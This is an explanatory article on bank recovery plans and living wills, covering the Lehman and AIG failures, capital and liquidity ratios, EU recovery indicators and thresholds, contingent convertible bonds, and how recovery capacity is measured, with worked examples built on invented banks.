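# Bank recovery plans and living wills, and what AI developers could take from them

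## What are recovery plans and living wills, and why must banks write them?

A recovery plan is a bank's own plan for restoring its finances after severe losses or heavy withdrawals, while the bank still controls itself. A resolution plan, or living will, sets out in advance how an authority or a court would wind down or restructure the bank after it failed, so that its essential services continue. Governments began to require such plans after the 2008 financial crisis, the United States in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the European Union in a directive of 2014. Companies that train the most capable AI models now face a similar question about what to have ready before something goes badly wrong.

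According to *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime* (Suska, 2017), the confidential versions of living wills reportedly run to tens of thousands of pages, and JPMorgan Chase, which had about $2.35 trillion of assets at the end of 2015, claimed to have more than a thousand employees working on its plan.

### Lehman Brothers and AIG

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy in the early hours of 15 September 2008. It had $700 billion of assets, more than 7,000 legal entities, and over 900,000 derivatives positions (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) with a face value of $35 trillion. Its officials started planning to wind it down only when they saw that failure was inevitable. They thought the process might take six months, with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On 14 September they learned that no support would come,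 and they filed within hours. People still disagree about whether the Federal Reserve had the legal power to lend to Lehman.

The damage reached people who had never dealt with Lehman. On 16 September the Reserve Primary Fund, a $62 billion money market fund that held Lehman's short-term debt, announced that its investors would take losses, the first such fund to do so in fourteen years. Investors withdrew more than $300 billion from similar funds in the rest of that week, and businesses that relied on those funds for short-term credit struggled to borrow.

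The derivatives caused more technical problems. When a company files for bankruptcy, an "automatic stay" normally stops its creditors from ending contracts and seizing its property. US law exempted derivatives from the stay, so Lehman's counterparties could all terminate at once, and most rushed to do so. Most of the contracts had no published price, so each pair of firms had to work out from the wording who owed whom. In one case, Suska reports, Lehman claimed $484 million from a firm that claimed $217 million from Lehman. Firms often could not get their collateral back because the holder had pledged it again in other deals or the bankruptcy had frozen the accounts it was in.

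On 16 September, by contrast, the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG). A cut in AIG's credit rating the day before had required it to hand over another $8.6 billion in collateral, which it did not have. The New York Fed and the Treasury arranged an $85 billion loan in exchange for 79.9% of the company, although the Federal Reserve did not clearly have the power to take shares in return for a loan. On 3 October Congress authorised up to $700 billion more to buy troubled assets.

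Within two days, officials had tried both options open to them. One spread panic, and the other committed public money on doubtful legal authority. Living wills came out of the search for another way to let a large financial firm fail.

### Capital and liquidity

Banks fail in two ways, both visible on a balance sheet. The bank below is invented, and its figures are in billions of dollars.

| What the bank owns | $bn | Where the money came from | $bn |
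|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and central bank reserves | 10 | Insured household deposits | 50 |
| Government bonds | 10 | Uninsured company deposits | 25 |
| Mortgages | 40 | Long-term bonds issued by the bank | 17 |
| Business loans | 40 | Equity | 8 |
| **Total** | **100** | **Total** | **100** |

Capital is mainly equity, the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes, rather than a reserve of cash. If business borrowers default and the bank writes off $4 billion of loans, its assets fall to $96 billion. It still owes depositors and bondholders $92 billion, so its equity halves to $4 billion. If its losses totaled more than $8 billion, it would owe more than it owned.

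Regulators track this with the CET1 (common equity tier 1) ratio, which is a bank's highest-quality capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. Safe assets count for little of their value and risky ones for all of it. If cash and government bonds have a weight of zero, mortgages 50% and business loans 100%, the example bank has $20 billion + $40 billion = $60 billion of risk-weighted assets. Its CET1 ratio is then 8/60, or 13.3%. After the $4 billion loss, the ratio is 4/56, or 7.1%. The international minimum is 4.5%, and regulators add buffers on top.

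Liquidity is the ability to pay people who want their money now. Here the measure is the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR), easily sold assets as a percentage of the cash outflows expected in 30 days of stress. The rules prescribe how much of each kind of deposit to treat as leaving. With 5% for the insured household deposits and 40% for the uninsured company deposits, expected outflows are 2.5 + 10 = $12.5 billion. The bank has $20 billion in cash and government bonds, so its LCR is 160%, against a minimum of 100%. (The real formula also credits the bank with some of the money due in from borrowers.)

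Suppose companies withdraw $18 billion of their $25 billion in a few days, far more than the 40% in the formula. The bank pays out all its cash and sells $8 billion of bonds. It has $2 billion of easily sold assets left, and its LCR is 38%. Its CET1 ratio is still 13.3%. If companies withdraw the last $7 billion too, the bank must raise $5 billion by selling loans quickly. At 80 cents on the dollar, it has to sell $6.25 billion of them and loses $1.25 billion of its equity. The shortage of cash has begun to cause a shortage of capital, which is why planners look at the two together.

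### Recovery, resolution and ordinary bankruptcy

In recovery, the bank's own managers act. The invented bank with a CET1 ratio of 7.1% might issue new shares or sell its mortgage business. A recovery plan lists such recovery options in advance, along with the thresholds, called recovery indicators, at which managers must start to consider them. The shareholders still own the bank, and customers may not notice anything.

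Resolution begins when recovery has failed or come too late. The bank is no longer in control, and the aim changes from saving it to protecting the services other people depend on, such as payments and access to deposits. Losses should fall on shareholders and creditors, partly through bail-in, which converts a failed bank's debt into equity.

Ordinary bankruptcy is designed to settle creditors' claims under court supervision. That suits a failed retailer, but a bank's depositors cannot wait months for a judge to approve their repayment, and a court dealing with one company's debts has no duty to keep the payment system running.

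In the United States, resolution and bankruptcy overlap because a banking group usually consists of a holding company that owns an insured bank. The holding company goes through bankruptcy like any other company, but when the insured bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures its deposits, takes it over as receiver. Jonathan Gould heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. In *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), he points out that a company's managers help prepare a bankruptcy filing and submit a plan to the court, but have no comparable role in an FDIC receivership.

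### Who writes which plan

The international standard is the *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions*, from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which the G20 countries coordinate financial regulation. The FSB adopted it in October 2011, the G20 leaders endorsed it at Cannes that November, and the current text is FSB (2024). According to its foreword, the standard aims to let authorities resolve financial firms without exposing taxpayers to loss from propping them up, while the firms' vital economic functions continue. Its twelve essential features start with an authority that has the legal powers to take over a failing firm. The list in FSB (2014) also covers funding in resolution, cooperation across borders, recovery and resolution planning, and assessments of resolvability (whether a firm could be resolved without serious disruption or public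 money). The Key Attributes have no legal force of their own, so each country has to write them into its law, and countries have divided the work of writing the plans differently.

In the US, the main requirement is in section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, which makes large bank holding companies write plans for their own "rapid and orderly resolution" that would work under the bankruptcy code. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve review the plans jointly. In May 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026), the two agencies found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the latest plans from the eight largest US groups and 56 foreign banks. The process may change, because the FDIC said the same month that it expected to discuss reconsidering parts of it with the Federal Reserve.

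The FDIC separately asks insured banks with $50 billion or more in assets for plans covering the bank itself. Gould objects that Congress never explicitly required these plans and that they have banks explaining to the FDIC how to do its job. He accepts the logic of section 165(d), where the managers who write the plan would also file the firm's bankruptcy. His distinction seems sound on who should write the plans, but it doesn't settle what a receiver needs to know about a bank before the bank fails.

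Under the EU's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014, banks write the recovery plans and public resolution authorities write the resolution plans. The authorities start from the information in the bank's recovery plan and add operational and financial data that the bank supplies in a set format, according to *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026), a memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. In the UK, banks are likewise responsible for recovery plans and the Bank of England for resolution plans.

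| | Who writes the recovery plan | Who writes the resolution plan | Who would carry out the resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| US holding company | The company, under Federal Reserve guidance of 2014 | The company, under section 165(d) | The company's managers, in a bankruptcy court |
| US insured bank | The bank, under OCC guidelines that ended on 1 May 2026 | The bank, for the FDIC | The FDIC as receiver |
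| EU bank | The bank | The resolution authority | The resolution authority |
| UK bank | The bank | The Bank of England | The Bank of England |

Recovery planning has been less firmly established in the US than in Europe. The OCC issued its guidelines in 2016 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets, raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018 and lowered it to $100 billion in 2024. The guidelines called for each bank's plan to include indicators of severe stress, a wide range of credible options for restoring its strength, an assessment of how each option would affect the bank, and procedures for escalating decisions to senior management or the board. The OCC withdrew the guidelines in a rule published on 1 April (Federal Register, 2026). Banks may still keep such plans, but the OCC will no longer examine for them.

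### Planning from an assumed failure

For all of these documents, planners assume a crisis has happened and work out what the bank would need. For a living will, they assume the bank has failed and work backwards to what must already be in place, without estimating how likely failure is. For example, someone must be able to list the derivatives contracts, and the payments system must keep running even if the company that employs its engineers is bankrupt. For a recovery plan, they assume something milder, severe losses or withdrawals that the bank has survived so far, and ask which businesses a buyer could take over quickly.

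Planning on the assumption that a bank will fail is useful because nobody knows how likely failure is. Very large banks rarely fail, and they change faster than new cases accumulate. Managers asked how likely their own bank is to fail will tend to answer "very unlikely", which may be true but stops them from discussing what they would do if it failed. Lehman's officials needed a list of contracts and collateral, however likely its failure had been a year earlier.

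Deciding how much to spend still requires an estimate of the probability of failure, but a rough one will do. Preparation is worth its cost if the yearly chance of failure is greater than the yearly cost of preparing divided by the harm that preparation would avert in a failure. In another invented example, a plan costs $50 million a year and would make a failure $40 billion less harmful, so the break-even chance is 0.05/40, or one in 800 a year. If one expert puts the yearly chance at one in 50 and another at one in 300, they disagree by a factor of six, but both estimates are above the break-even chance, so both experts should conclude that the plan is worth paying for.

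That sum depends on the plan working, and critics doubt this most. The OCC dropped recovery plans because it judged much of the documentation "scenario-dependent or otherwise conjectural" and so likely to be of little use in a real crisis. Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, said in June 2026 that he doubted the value of long narrative plans built on "hypothetical failure scenarios", the ABA Banking Journal reported. Commenters who defended the OCC's guidelines said that planning teaches each part of a bank its role, and that a bank without a plan may panic and quickly destroy value. Neither side offered much evidence. Two commenters complained that the OCC had published no data for its view, and the agency replied that it relied on its supervisors' observations and expert judgement.

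Writing the plans costs little compared with a bank failure. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to cut more than half of the required content from its plans for insured banks and to raise the asset threshold to $100 billion, which would exempt 16 of the 48 banks now covered. It estimated the saving at about $68 million across all the banks, averaged over twelve years. Gould cites an estimate by Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, that the FDIC has spent at least $45 billion more than necessary on resolving failed banks over fifteen years, or about $3 billion a year. If the $68 million is also a yearly figure, the requirements the FDIC would drop would pay for themselves if they reduced that excess by 2% to 3%. The comparison is rough, since many of those failed banks were too small to file plans, and Gould suspects that planning may have made the FDIC's performance worse.

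The FDIC's proposal would drop the failure scenario and the bank's own resolution strategy, but it would also add requirements. The new items listed by Cleary Gottlieb include mapping the bank's computer systems, identifying key staff who also work for an affiliate, and reporting the end-of-day cut-off times for processing deposits and loans, so that the FDIC knows when it can halt or redirect the movement of funds. Officials need these facts on the night a bank closes, whether bad loans or a run on deposits closed it. Banks would still have to plan on the assumption that they had failed, but they would no longer have to describe a hypothetical cause. These cuts look reasonable when the FDIC, as receiver, will write its own strategy anyway. They would make less sense for a holding company, whose managers would have to carry out the strategy themselves before a bankruptcy judge.

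The method helps less with recovery plans. A bank in resolution has clearly failed, but a bank getting into trouble may look healthy to its own managers for weeks. By the time they agree that it is in trouble, there may be no buyers left for its subsidiaries.

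## How does a bank know when to start its recovery plan?

A bank chooses its recovery indicators in calm times, because during a bad quarter managers can usually find a reason to delay acting.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for the EU's bank supervisors, explains how to choose these indicators in its *Guidelines on recovery plan indicators under Article 9 of Directive 2014/59/EU* (2021). It issued a first version in 2015 and revised it after asking supervisors how the indicators had performed in the Covid-19 outbreak and in earlier crises at individual banks. The revision took effect in February 2022, and the EBA's page *Guidelines on recovery plans indicators* still lists it as applicable.

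### What the bank watches

The EBA sorts the indicators into six categories. Every bank must cover capital, liquidity, profitability and asset quality. A bank may leave out the other two, market-based and macroeconomic indicators, if it convinces its supervisor that they are irrelevant to its business.

| Category | EBA's minimum list | Can the bank argue out of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | CET1 ratio; total capital ratio; leverage ratio (capital against assets without risk weights); loss-absorbing capacity | No |
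| Liquidity | LCR; net stable funding ratio (long-term funding against the assets that need it); unpledged assets that a central bank would accept as collateral; the bank's own measure of its liquidity | No |
| Profitability | Return on assets or on equity; large operational losses, such as fraud or fines | No |
| Asset quality | Growth in loans that borrowers have stopped repaying; money set aside against those loans | No |
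| Market-based | Credit rating; cost of insuring the bank's debt against default; share price | Yes |
| Macroeconomic | Change in GDP; cost of insuring the government's debt against default | Yes |

A bank may also replace a single indicator with a more relevant one from the same category, but it must keep at least one indicator in each of the four mandatory categories.

The categories matter because a problem affects them in a rough order. A borrower misses payments, the bank sets money aside, its profit falls, and its CET1 ratio drops last. The EBA accepts that capital indicators leave less time to react than the others, and asks banks to add projections of future capital.

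Banks did not always choose indicators that matched their own weaknesses. ECB Banking Supervision, the arm of the European Central Bank that directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, reviewed their plans in its *Report on recovery plans* (2018). Among the banks with the largest operational losses, fewer than half had an indicator for such losses. Fewer than half of the banks with high credit risk tracked how much money they had set aside against bad loans, and only a few banks used forward-looking indicators. Banks responded by adding indicators, from an average of about 14 per plan in the 2017 round to 22 in the 2019 round, according to two later ECB reviews, *Benchmarking of Recovery Plans (cycle 2018/19)* and *Benchmarking of Recovery Plans*, which covers the 2019 plans.

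### Where to put the threshold

The European Banking Authority (EBA) wants banks to use a "traffic light" system. A bank sets an early warning level above the threshold that starts its recovery process, so that the board learns a ratio is falling before it reaches that threshold. The bank is obliged to notify its supervisor only when the ratio breaches the threshold, which is the red light.

A bank has to consider five things when it sets the red light. The first is its overall recovery capacity, meaning how much of its financial position its recovery options could restore. A bank with few options needs an earlier red light. The second is how long the options take, including the time regulators need to approve them. The third is how late in a crisis each option would still work. For example, investors are less willing to buy new shares in a bank that is about to breach its capital requirement.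 The fourth is how fast the bank could deteriorate, which depends partly on how varied its business is. The fifth is how well the red light fits the limits the bank already uses in its everyday risk management.

A hypothetical bank shows how these conflict. The law requires it to hold a CET1 ratio of at least 6%, or 9.5% with buffers, and it sets its recovery indicator at 10.5%. Its main recovery option, selling a subsidiary, takes nine months.

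| | Losing 0.5 points a quarter | Losing 2 points a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| From 10.5% to 9.5%, the top of the buffers | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| From 10.5% to 6%, the legal minimum | 9 quarters (27 months) | 2.25 quarters (under 7 months) |
| Could a nine-month sale close before 6%? | Yes, with 18 months to spare | No |

The same threshold leaves plenty of time in one crisis and too little in the other. In the fast case, the bank would have to start the sale at 12% to finish before reaching 6%, and at 15.5% to finish before touching its buffers. The average CET1 ratio of the 105 banks under ECB supervision was 16.1% in the second quarter of 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues results of 2025 SREP and supervisory priorities for 2026-28*. An average bank with its threshold at 15.5% would always be one poor quarter away from a breach, and its board would soon stop taking the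 alarm seriously.

The EBA's partial answer is for banks to measure change as well as level. Suppose the invented bank starts at 14%, loses 2 points a quarter and calculates its ratio at the end of each quarter. With only the 10.5% threshold, it sees no breach until the second quarter-end, when the ratio is 10% and six months remain. If any fall of more than 1 point in a quarter also triggered an alert, the bank would get one at the first quarter-end, when the ratio is 12% and it has exactly the nine months it needs. However, a non-recurring write-off would also trigger this alert.

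### Too late and too close to the minimum

When the EBA revised its guidelines, it reported that banks had often breached their indicators too late in a crisis, and that many had set capital and liquidity thresholds too close to the legal requirements. It now generally expects capital thresholds to be above the buffers. A bank that wants a lower threshold must show that its recovery options would still work after it had used some or all of its buffers. The threshold for the liquidity coverage ratio must be above the legal minimum of 100%.

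The two ECB reviews show where large banks had set their CET1 thresholds. "Guidance" here means extra capital, above the buffers, that the supervisor expects a bank to hold but cannot legally require.

| Position of the CET1 threshold | 2017 plans | 2018 plans | 2019 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the minimum requirement | 1% of banks | 0% | 0% |
| Within the buffers | 32% | 18% | 20% |
| Within the guidance | 38% | 48% | 30% |
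| Above the guidance | 29% | 34% | 50% |

Under pressure from the ECB, most banks had raised their capital thresholds before the EBA changed its guidelines. Liquidity thresholds looked worse. In the 2019 plans, the largest international banks had an average LCR threshold of 102%, two percentage points above the legal minimum, while small lenders averaged 119%.

A higher threshold is not necessarily well chosen. The ECB's 2018 report compared the room each bank left between its threshold and its minimum with the bank's recovery capacity, and found no visible relationship, although EBA guidelines already told banks to take capacity into account. Banks with weak recovery options did not tend to set higher thresholds so that they would start earlier. Many had probably picked a level their supervisor would accept, without working back from the time their own options needed.

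Several banks and industry bodies opposed moving the thresholds above the buffers. They argued that buffers exist for use in bad times, and that a threshold above the buffer discourages a bank from using it. One respondent, in a *Response to consultation on draft revised Guidelines on recovery plans indicators*, added that a traffic light system gives managers enough time even when the red threshold is low, because the amber one comes first. The EBA replied that crossing a threshold only obliges a bank to consider whether it needs to act, so it can still use the buffer. That answers the first objection in principle, but a bank that has to explain itself to its supervisor may well feel discouraged. The second objection is weaker, because a bank has no duty to tell its supervisor about an amber light, and its managers can leave it on for as long as they like.

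### Relief during Covid-19

In early 2020 ECB Banking Supervision let banks operate below their capital guidance and capital conservation buffer so that they could keep lending through the pandemic. Because banks had set their recovery thresholds in relation to capital requirements, this raised the question of whether those thresholds should come down too.

The EBA decided that recovery thresholds should not fall automatically when supervisors grant relief from capital requirements. Supervisors grant that relief to a whole banking system to keep credit flowing, and it doesn't make an individual bank safer. Recovery options also take longer and raise less money in a general crisis, which is a reason for an earlier alarm. If the invented bank had received 2.5 points of relief and lowered its threshold from 10.5% to 8%, the alarm would have gone off almost four months later, with capital falling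 2 points a quarter. The bank would then have had one quarter left before it reached the legal minimum.

A bank can still ask its supervisor to approve a new threshold, for instance because its business has changed. The new threshold must meet the five calibration tests and stay above the minimum requirement, and the change must not defeat the purpose of the relief. Two respondents to the EBA's consultation thought thresholds should fall when requirements fall, while another thought even these exceptions were too generous.

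Few banks drew heavily on the relief. Reuters' *Nine euro zone banks ate into capital buffer since pandemic* (2021) reported that nine had used their buffers and that four of them barely met their requirements even with the relief.

The pandemic also exposed indicators that moved too slowly. *COVID-19 exposes weaknesses in banks' recovery plans* (ECB Banking Supervision, 2021) reports that only 28% of the large banks had reported a breach of a macroeconomic indicator by 31 August 2020. A month earlier, forecasters had expected the euro area economy to have shrunk by more than 12% in the second quarter, by far the largest fall in the EU's history. Statisticians publish GDP only after a quarter ends, so a bank that waits for the figure reacts long after a lockdown has begun. The delay did little harm because governments and central banks were supporting borrowers, and few of these banks came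 close to failing. In a crisis without that support, it could have held up a bank's response by months.

### The clock

Until 2021, the EBA had set no deadline for reporting a breach, and some banks could wait a long time before telling anyone. Now a bank has one business day from the breach to alert its management body, and at most one more business day to notify its supervisor.

The managers then decide whether to act. If they do, they give the supervisor a list of feasible options and a timetable. If they don't, they must explain why and, where appropriate, show how the indicator will recover without intervention. The supervisor checks that people at the right level discussed the breach and that their reasoning is sound. It can also ask for monthly values for all the bank's indicators, or more frequent ones in a crisis.

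Some banks wanted prompt reporting to apply only to breaches of capital and liquidity indicators, arguing that a bank can do nothing about GDP. The EBA refused, because a recession the bank can't influence may still be a reason to start its recovery plan.

Two business days is quick for a bank losing capital but slow for one losing deposits. The bank in the previous section had $20 billion in cash and government bonds and an LCR of 160%. Suppose it sets its LCR threshold at 105%, and companies withdraw $6 billion a day for three business days.

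| | LCR at close of business | Cash and bonds left | What the clock requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 139% | $14 billion | Nothing |
| Day 2 | 104% | $8 billion | The threshold is breached |
| Day 3 | 38% | $2 billion | Latest time to alert management |
| Day 4 | Below 38% if the run continues | Under $2 billion | Latest time to notify the supervisor |

A bank could comply fully and still report its breach after the money had gone. Two days is the outer limit, and in practice the bank's treasurer would report the breach by phone on the first day. But the runs of 2023 were faster than this one, and a deadline in business days gives little protection against them. In this example, an indicator based on the one-day change in the LCR would have been triggered a day earlier.

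### Should a breach force the bank to act?

Article 9 of *Directive 2014/59/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the law behind the guidelines, lets a bank take recovery action before it has breached any indicator, and lets it decline to act after a breach. The bank must notify its supervisor of either decision without delay. The ECB encourages banks to use the option to act before a breach, and to let staff escalate a concern on expert judgement alone, because some problems don't show up in any indicator.

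The main argument for discretion is that many alarms are false. If a bank has 22 indicators, and each has a 5% chance in any year of crossing its threshold for some harmless reason, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 68%. The true figure would be lower, because this calculation treats the indicators as independent and real ones move together. A bank that had to sell a subsidiary after every alarm could be forced to sell one needlessly. Also, no one can say in advance which action will fit, because a breach caused by fraud calls for a different response from one caused by a fall in house prices.

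Forced action can also cause the panic it is supposed to prevent. If investors knew that the invented bank had to issue new shares when its capital fell to 10.5%, they would sell its existing shares at 11%, before the new ones diluted their holdings. The falling price would make the new shares harder to sell and might frighten depositors. A private conversation with a supervisor carries less of that risk. The EBA was also able to ask for high thresholds partly because crossing one commits a bank to little. Had a breach forced a sale, banks would have fought much harder to keep their thresholds low.

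But discretion leaves the decision to the people with the most reason to delay it. Selling a good business at a poor price means admitting failure, and shareholders may prefer to wait and hope, since they can lose no more than their investment. There is some evidence for this worry. The banks themselves proposed the thresholds that proved too low and too late, and they did so in calm conditions, when it was easier to be realistic. In the invented bank's fast case, a sale started on the day of the breach would already finish more than two months too late, so every week of discussion makes things worse.

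Banking does have automatic triggers. When an EU bank's capital falls into its buffers, the law limits its dividends, bonuses and the interest on some of its bonds, regardless of its managers' judgment.

Contingent convertible bonds go further, because they turn into shares, or are cancelled, if the bank's CET1 ratio falls below a level written in the contract. The international minimum for that level is 5.125%, and many banks have used 7%. Suppose the invented bank has $60 billion of risk-weighted assets and $1.2 billion of these bonds with a 7% trigger. At 7% it has $4.2 billion of CET1 capital. Conversion adds $1.2 billion, which raises the ratio to 9% without the bank having to find a buyer or hold a board meeting. It brings in no cash, because the investors paid for their bonds years before, so it does nothing directly to stop a run. It also comes late, since a ratio falling 2 points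 a quarter reaches 7% more than five months after the recovery indicator is breached and only six weeks before it reaches the legal minimum.

Researchers disagree about whether a better trigger is possible. Accounting ratios change slowly. *Capital Discipline* (2011), a speech by Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, compared large banks that failed or needed rescue in 2008 with those that did not. The two groups had reported almost indistinguishable capital ratios before the crisis, while measures based on market prices had separated them well in advance.

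That suggests tying conversion to the share price, but Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang, in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (2015), found that the price can itself depend on whether investors expect conversion. Suppose the bonds convert if the share price falls to $8, and a share is worth $10 without conversion but $7 with it, because conversion transfers value to the bondholders. If investors expect no conversion, they pay $10 and none happens. If they expect conversion, they pay $7 and cause it, so the same bank could have either price. If conversion favours the shareholders instead, there may be no price consistent with investors' expectations. Sundaresan and Wang concluded that a single stable price exists only when investors expect conversion to transfer no value between shareholders and bondholders, but then conversion would no longer punish reckless managers.

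Paul Glasserman and Behzad Nouri were more optimistic in *Market-Triggered Changes in Capital Structure* (2016). In their model, continuous trading lets prices adjust as the trigger approaches, and this largely removes the problem as long as conversion hurts shareholders.

Real cases have not settled the argument. Holders of such bonds lost their money at Banco Popular in 2017 and at Credit Suisse in 2023 because authorities stepped in, and neither bank's ratio had reached the written trigger by then.

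Whether a trigger should set off an action automatically depends on the action. The break-even calculation for writing a plan applies here too. If one breach in ten signals real trouble, a forced sale that costs the bank $500 million has to avert more than $5 billion of harm each time it is needed. Calling a board meeting costs almost nothing, and a suspended dividend can be paid later. The EU makes escalation and limits on payouts automatic and leaves anything larger to discretion, which by this reasoning is about right for a bank that is losing capital slowly. The case for this arrangement is much weaker in a run, when the bank mainly needs to pledge collateral and borrow from the central bank, and a delay of one day can decide the outcome.

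Starting a recovery plan on time also depends on supervisors who will challenge a bank that chooses to wait. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, found in 2018 that the European Central Bank had no common set of indicators with clear thresholds for spotting a deteriorating bank, and that it did not systematically use the results of recovery planning to identify crises. EU lawmakers have since amended the rules on when supervisors may intervene early. According to the law firm Freshfields, the new rules simplify the triggers for intervention and generally apply from 11 May 2028.

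## Will the recovery options work when the whole system is under stress?

Even a bank that starts its recovery plan on time needs options that work, and most banks choose from much the same list. The EBA's *Draft Guidelines on overall recovery capacity in recovery planning* (2022), a consultation paper, list eight options for a fictional bank. The table adds who has to cooperate with each option and what is likely to happen if many banks try it at once.

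| Option | Mainly improves | Who has to cooperate | If many banks do it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue new shares | Capital | Investors | Banks compete for the same investors |
| Sell a subsidiary | Capital | A buyer, and regulators who approve the sale | The likeliest buyers are other banks, which are short of capital too |
| Sell loan portfolios or shareholdings | Capital and liquidity | Buyers | Prices fall for every seller |
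| Cut back lending | Capital | Nobody | Borrowers can't refinance, and more of them default |
| Cancel dividends | Capital | Nobody | It works, if there were profits to pay out |
| Skip bonuses | Capital, slightly | Staff, where contracts protect their pay | It works, with the same condition |
| Offer large investors new terms on the bank's own debt | Liquidity | Those investors | They ask for better terms |
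| Borrow from the central bank | Liquidity | The central bank | It works while the bank has assets to pledge |

The 2014 directive forbids a bank to count on a government rescue in its recovery plan. The plan can include ordinary central bank lending if it explains when the bank would apply and which assets it would pledge.

### Turning the list into a number

Supervisors want to know a bank's overall recovery capacity, meaning how much its recovery options could achieve together. The bank gives this as a range over several severe scenarios. EU law already required the figure, but banks calculated it in many different ways and some left it out. The EBA's *Guidelines on overall recovery capacity in recovery planning* (2023) therefore prescribe four steps for working it out.

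For each scenario, the bank first selects the options that would be available and drops any with a low chance of success. It has to consider its own or its peers' experience with each option, how well it has prepared, and what might get in the way. A subsidiary that depends on its parent's operations, for example, is hard to sell quickly.

It then adjusts for conflicts between the options. A bank that has sold a loan portfolio can't also package the same loans into bonds. Stopping dividends may deter the investors who would have bought new shares, and a bank with one small team of specialists can't prepare five portfolio sales at once.

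The third step is to add up the effects, starting from the breach of the indicator that would lead the bank to act. Effects on capital count only if they arrive within 18 months, and effects on liquidity only if they arrive within six months. The bank has to use its balance sheet as it would stand at each point, because the options interact. For example, the invented bank from the previous section has a CET1 ratio of 7% when it has $4.2 billion of capital and $60 billion of risk-weighted assets. Issuing $1.2 billion of shares would raise the ratio by 2 points, as the bond conversion did. Selling $10 billion of business loans at full value would raise it by 1.4 points, because risk-weighted assets would fall to $50 billion. Those gains add up to 3.4 points, but doing both would give the bank $5.4 billion of capital against $50 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 10.8% and a gain of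 3.8 points.

Finally, the bank reports the lowest and highest totals across its scenarios, separately for capital and liquidity.

The draft guidelines allowed only 12 months for capital. Banks replied that this would exclude many sales of subsidiaries, since regulatory approval often adds four months or more. The EBA then extended the period.

### Why the scenario has to end close to failure

In a mild scenario, a bank might need only two of its options, and the exercise would not test the rest. The EBA therefore requires scenarios that would bring the bank near default if it took no recovery action. In practice, its capital or liquidity has to fall below the legal minimum. For the hypothetical bank in the previous section, that means a CET1 ratio below 6%. Supervisors should disregard a capacity figure that comes from a scenario they judge too mild.

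A very well-capitalised bank may argue that no plausible scenario would take its capital that low, but it must still show that the scenario would threaten its survival. There is no such exception for liquidity, because any bank can lose its funding very quickly.

The European Banking Federation (EBF), which represents Europe's national banking associations, objected strongly, arguing in its *Response to consultation on draft Guidelines on the overall recovery capacity* that a bank below its minimum requirement belongs in resolution. The EBF also saw a contradiction with the rules on indicators, which tell banks to set their thresholds above the buffers. A bank that followed those rules would have acted long before it reached the minimum.

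The second point is mistaken about the purpose of the unmanaged case. Supervisors use it as a baseline to measure how much difference the options make, and nobody expects a bank to do nothing while its capital falls. The EBF has a stronger argument about comparisons between banks. A bank with a CET1 ratio of 18% needs a far worse scenario to reach 6% than a bank with 12%, and its subsidiaries would sell for less in that scenario. The stronger bank could then report the smaller recovery capacity. The guidelines let supervisors take this into account when they decide how serious a weak result is, but the comparison remains awkward.

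The federation instead proposed comparing banks on what their recovery options would bring in without assuming any stress scenario. Banks may calculate that figure as a reference value. It would be easier to compare, but it would assume normal markets, which a bank is unlikely to have when it most needs the options.

### The EBA's fictional bank

The EBA illustrated the method with "Institution XYZ", a medium-sized bank that has all eight options and faces three scenarios. The first is a slow crisis across the whole system, which mainly reduces the bank's capital. The second is a fast crisis at the bank alone, which causes it to lose liquidity. The third combines the two. These are the gains from its recovery options, with 450 basis points written as 4.5 percentage points.

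| Scenario | CET1 ratio | Leverage ratio | LCR | Net stable funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-wide, slow | +4.5 points | +2.5 | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Single bank, fast | Not relevant | Not relevant | +70 points | +6 |
| Combined | +3.6 points | +1.8 | +40 points | +3.5 |
| **Overall recovery capacity** | **3.6 to 4.5** | **1.8 to 2.5** | **40 to 70** | **3.5 to 6** |

In the paper's example, the bank ends above its CET1 recovery threshold in both capital scenarios. The paper used the draft's 12-month period for capital, so the same bank might report a little more under the final rules.

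Recovery capacity is the difference a bank's options make compared with doing nothing. Suppose a bank breaches its threshold at 10.5%, would sink to 5.9% if it did nothing, and reaches 10.4% with its options. Its capacity is 4.5 points, even though it finishes a tenth of a point below where it started. The EBA gave this definition in reply to the EBF, which had noticed that the draft was unclear.

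The liquidity figures need more caution than the capital ones. Seventy points over six months would be a strong result in a slow crisis, but the hypothetical run in the previous section used up nearly all of a bank's cash in three business days. A single figure for six months doesn't show how much of the money would arrive in the first week.

### How supervisors mark the figure down

Supervisors don't have to accept a bank's arithmetic. Under the EBA guidelines they can lengthen a timetable, reduce an expected gain or strike out an option altogether, and they can compare the bank with its peers. Their adjusted figure can be equal to the bank's or lower, but never higher. They then score it:

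- "Satisfactory" if the options bring the bank back above its recovery thresholds.
- "Adequate with potential room for improvement" if they bring it back only above its minimum requirements plus buffers.
- "Weak" if they leave it below that level.

Supervisors can adjust the score based on other evidence, such as whether the bank has ever carried out the options. If the score is weak, they either identify a specific improvement or declare the plan materially deficient, in which case the bank has to submit a new one.

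According to ECB Banking Supervision's *Challenging banks’ capacity to recover from severe crises* (2021), most banks had somewhat overestimated their capacity to recover. Supervisors tested the recovery options under a very severe scenario and estimated that they would add 15% less capital than the banks had projected. They disagreed with almost 30% of the banks' "highly feasible" ratings, and thought the timetable was too short for a quarter of the share issues and disposals they analysed. They had fewer concerns about liquidity, and found the timing most realistic for cost savings and other measures under the bank's own control.

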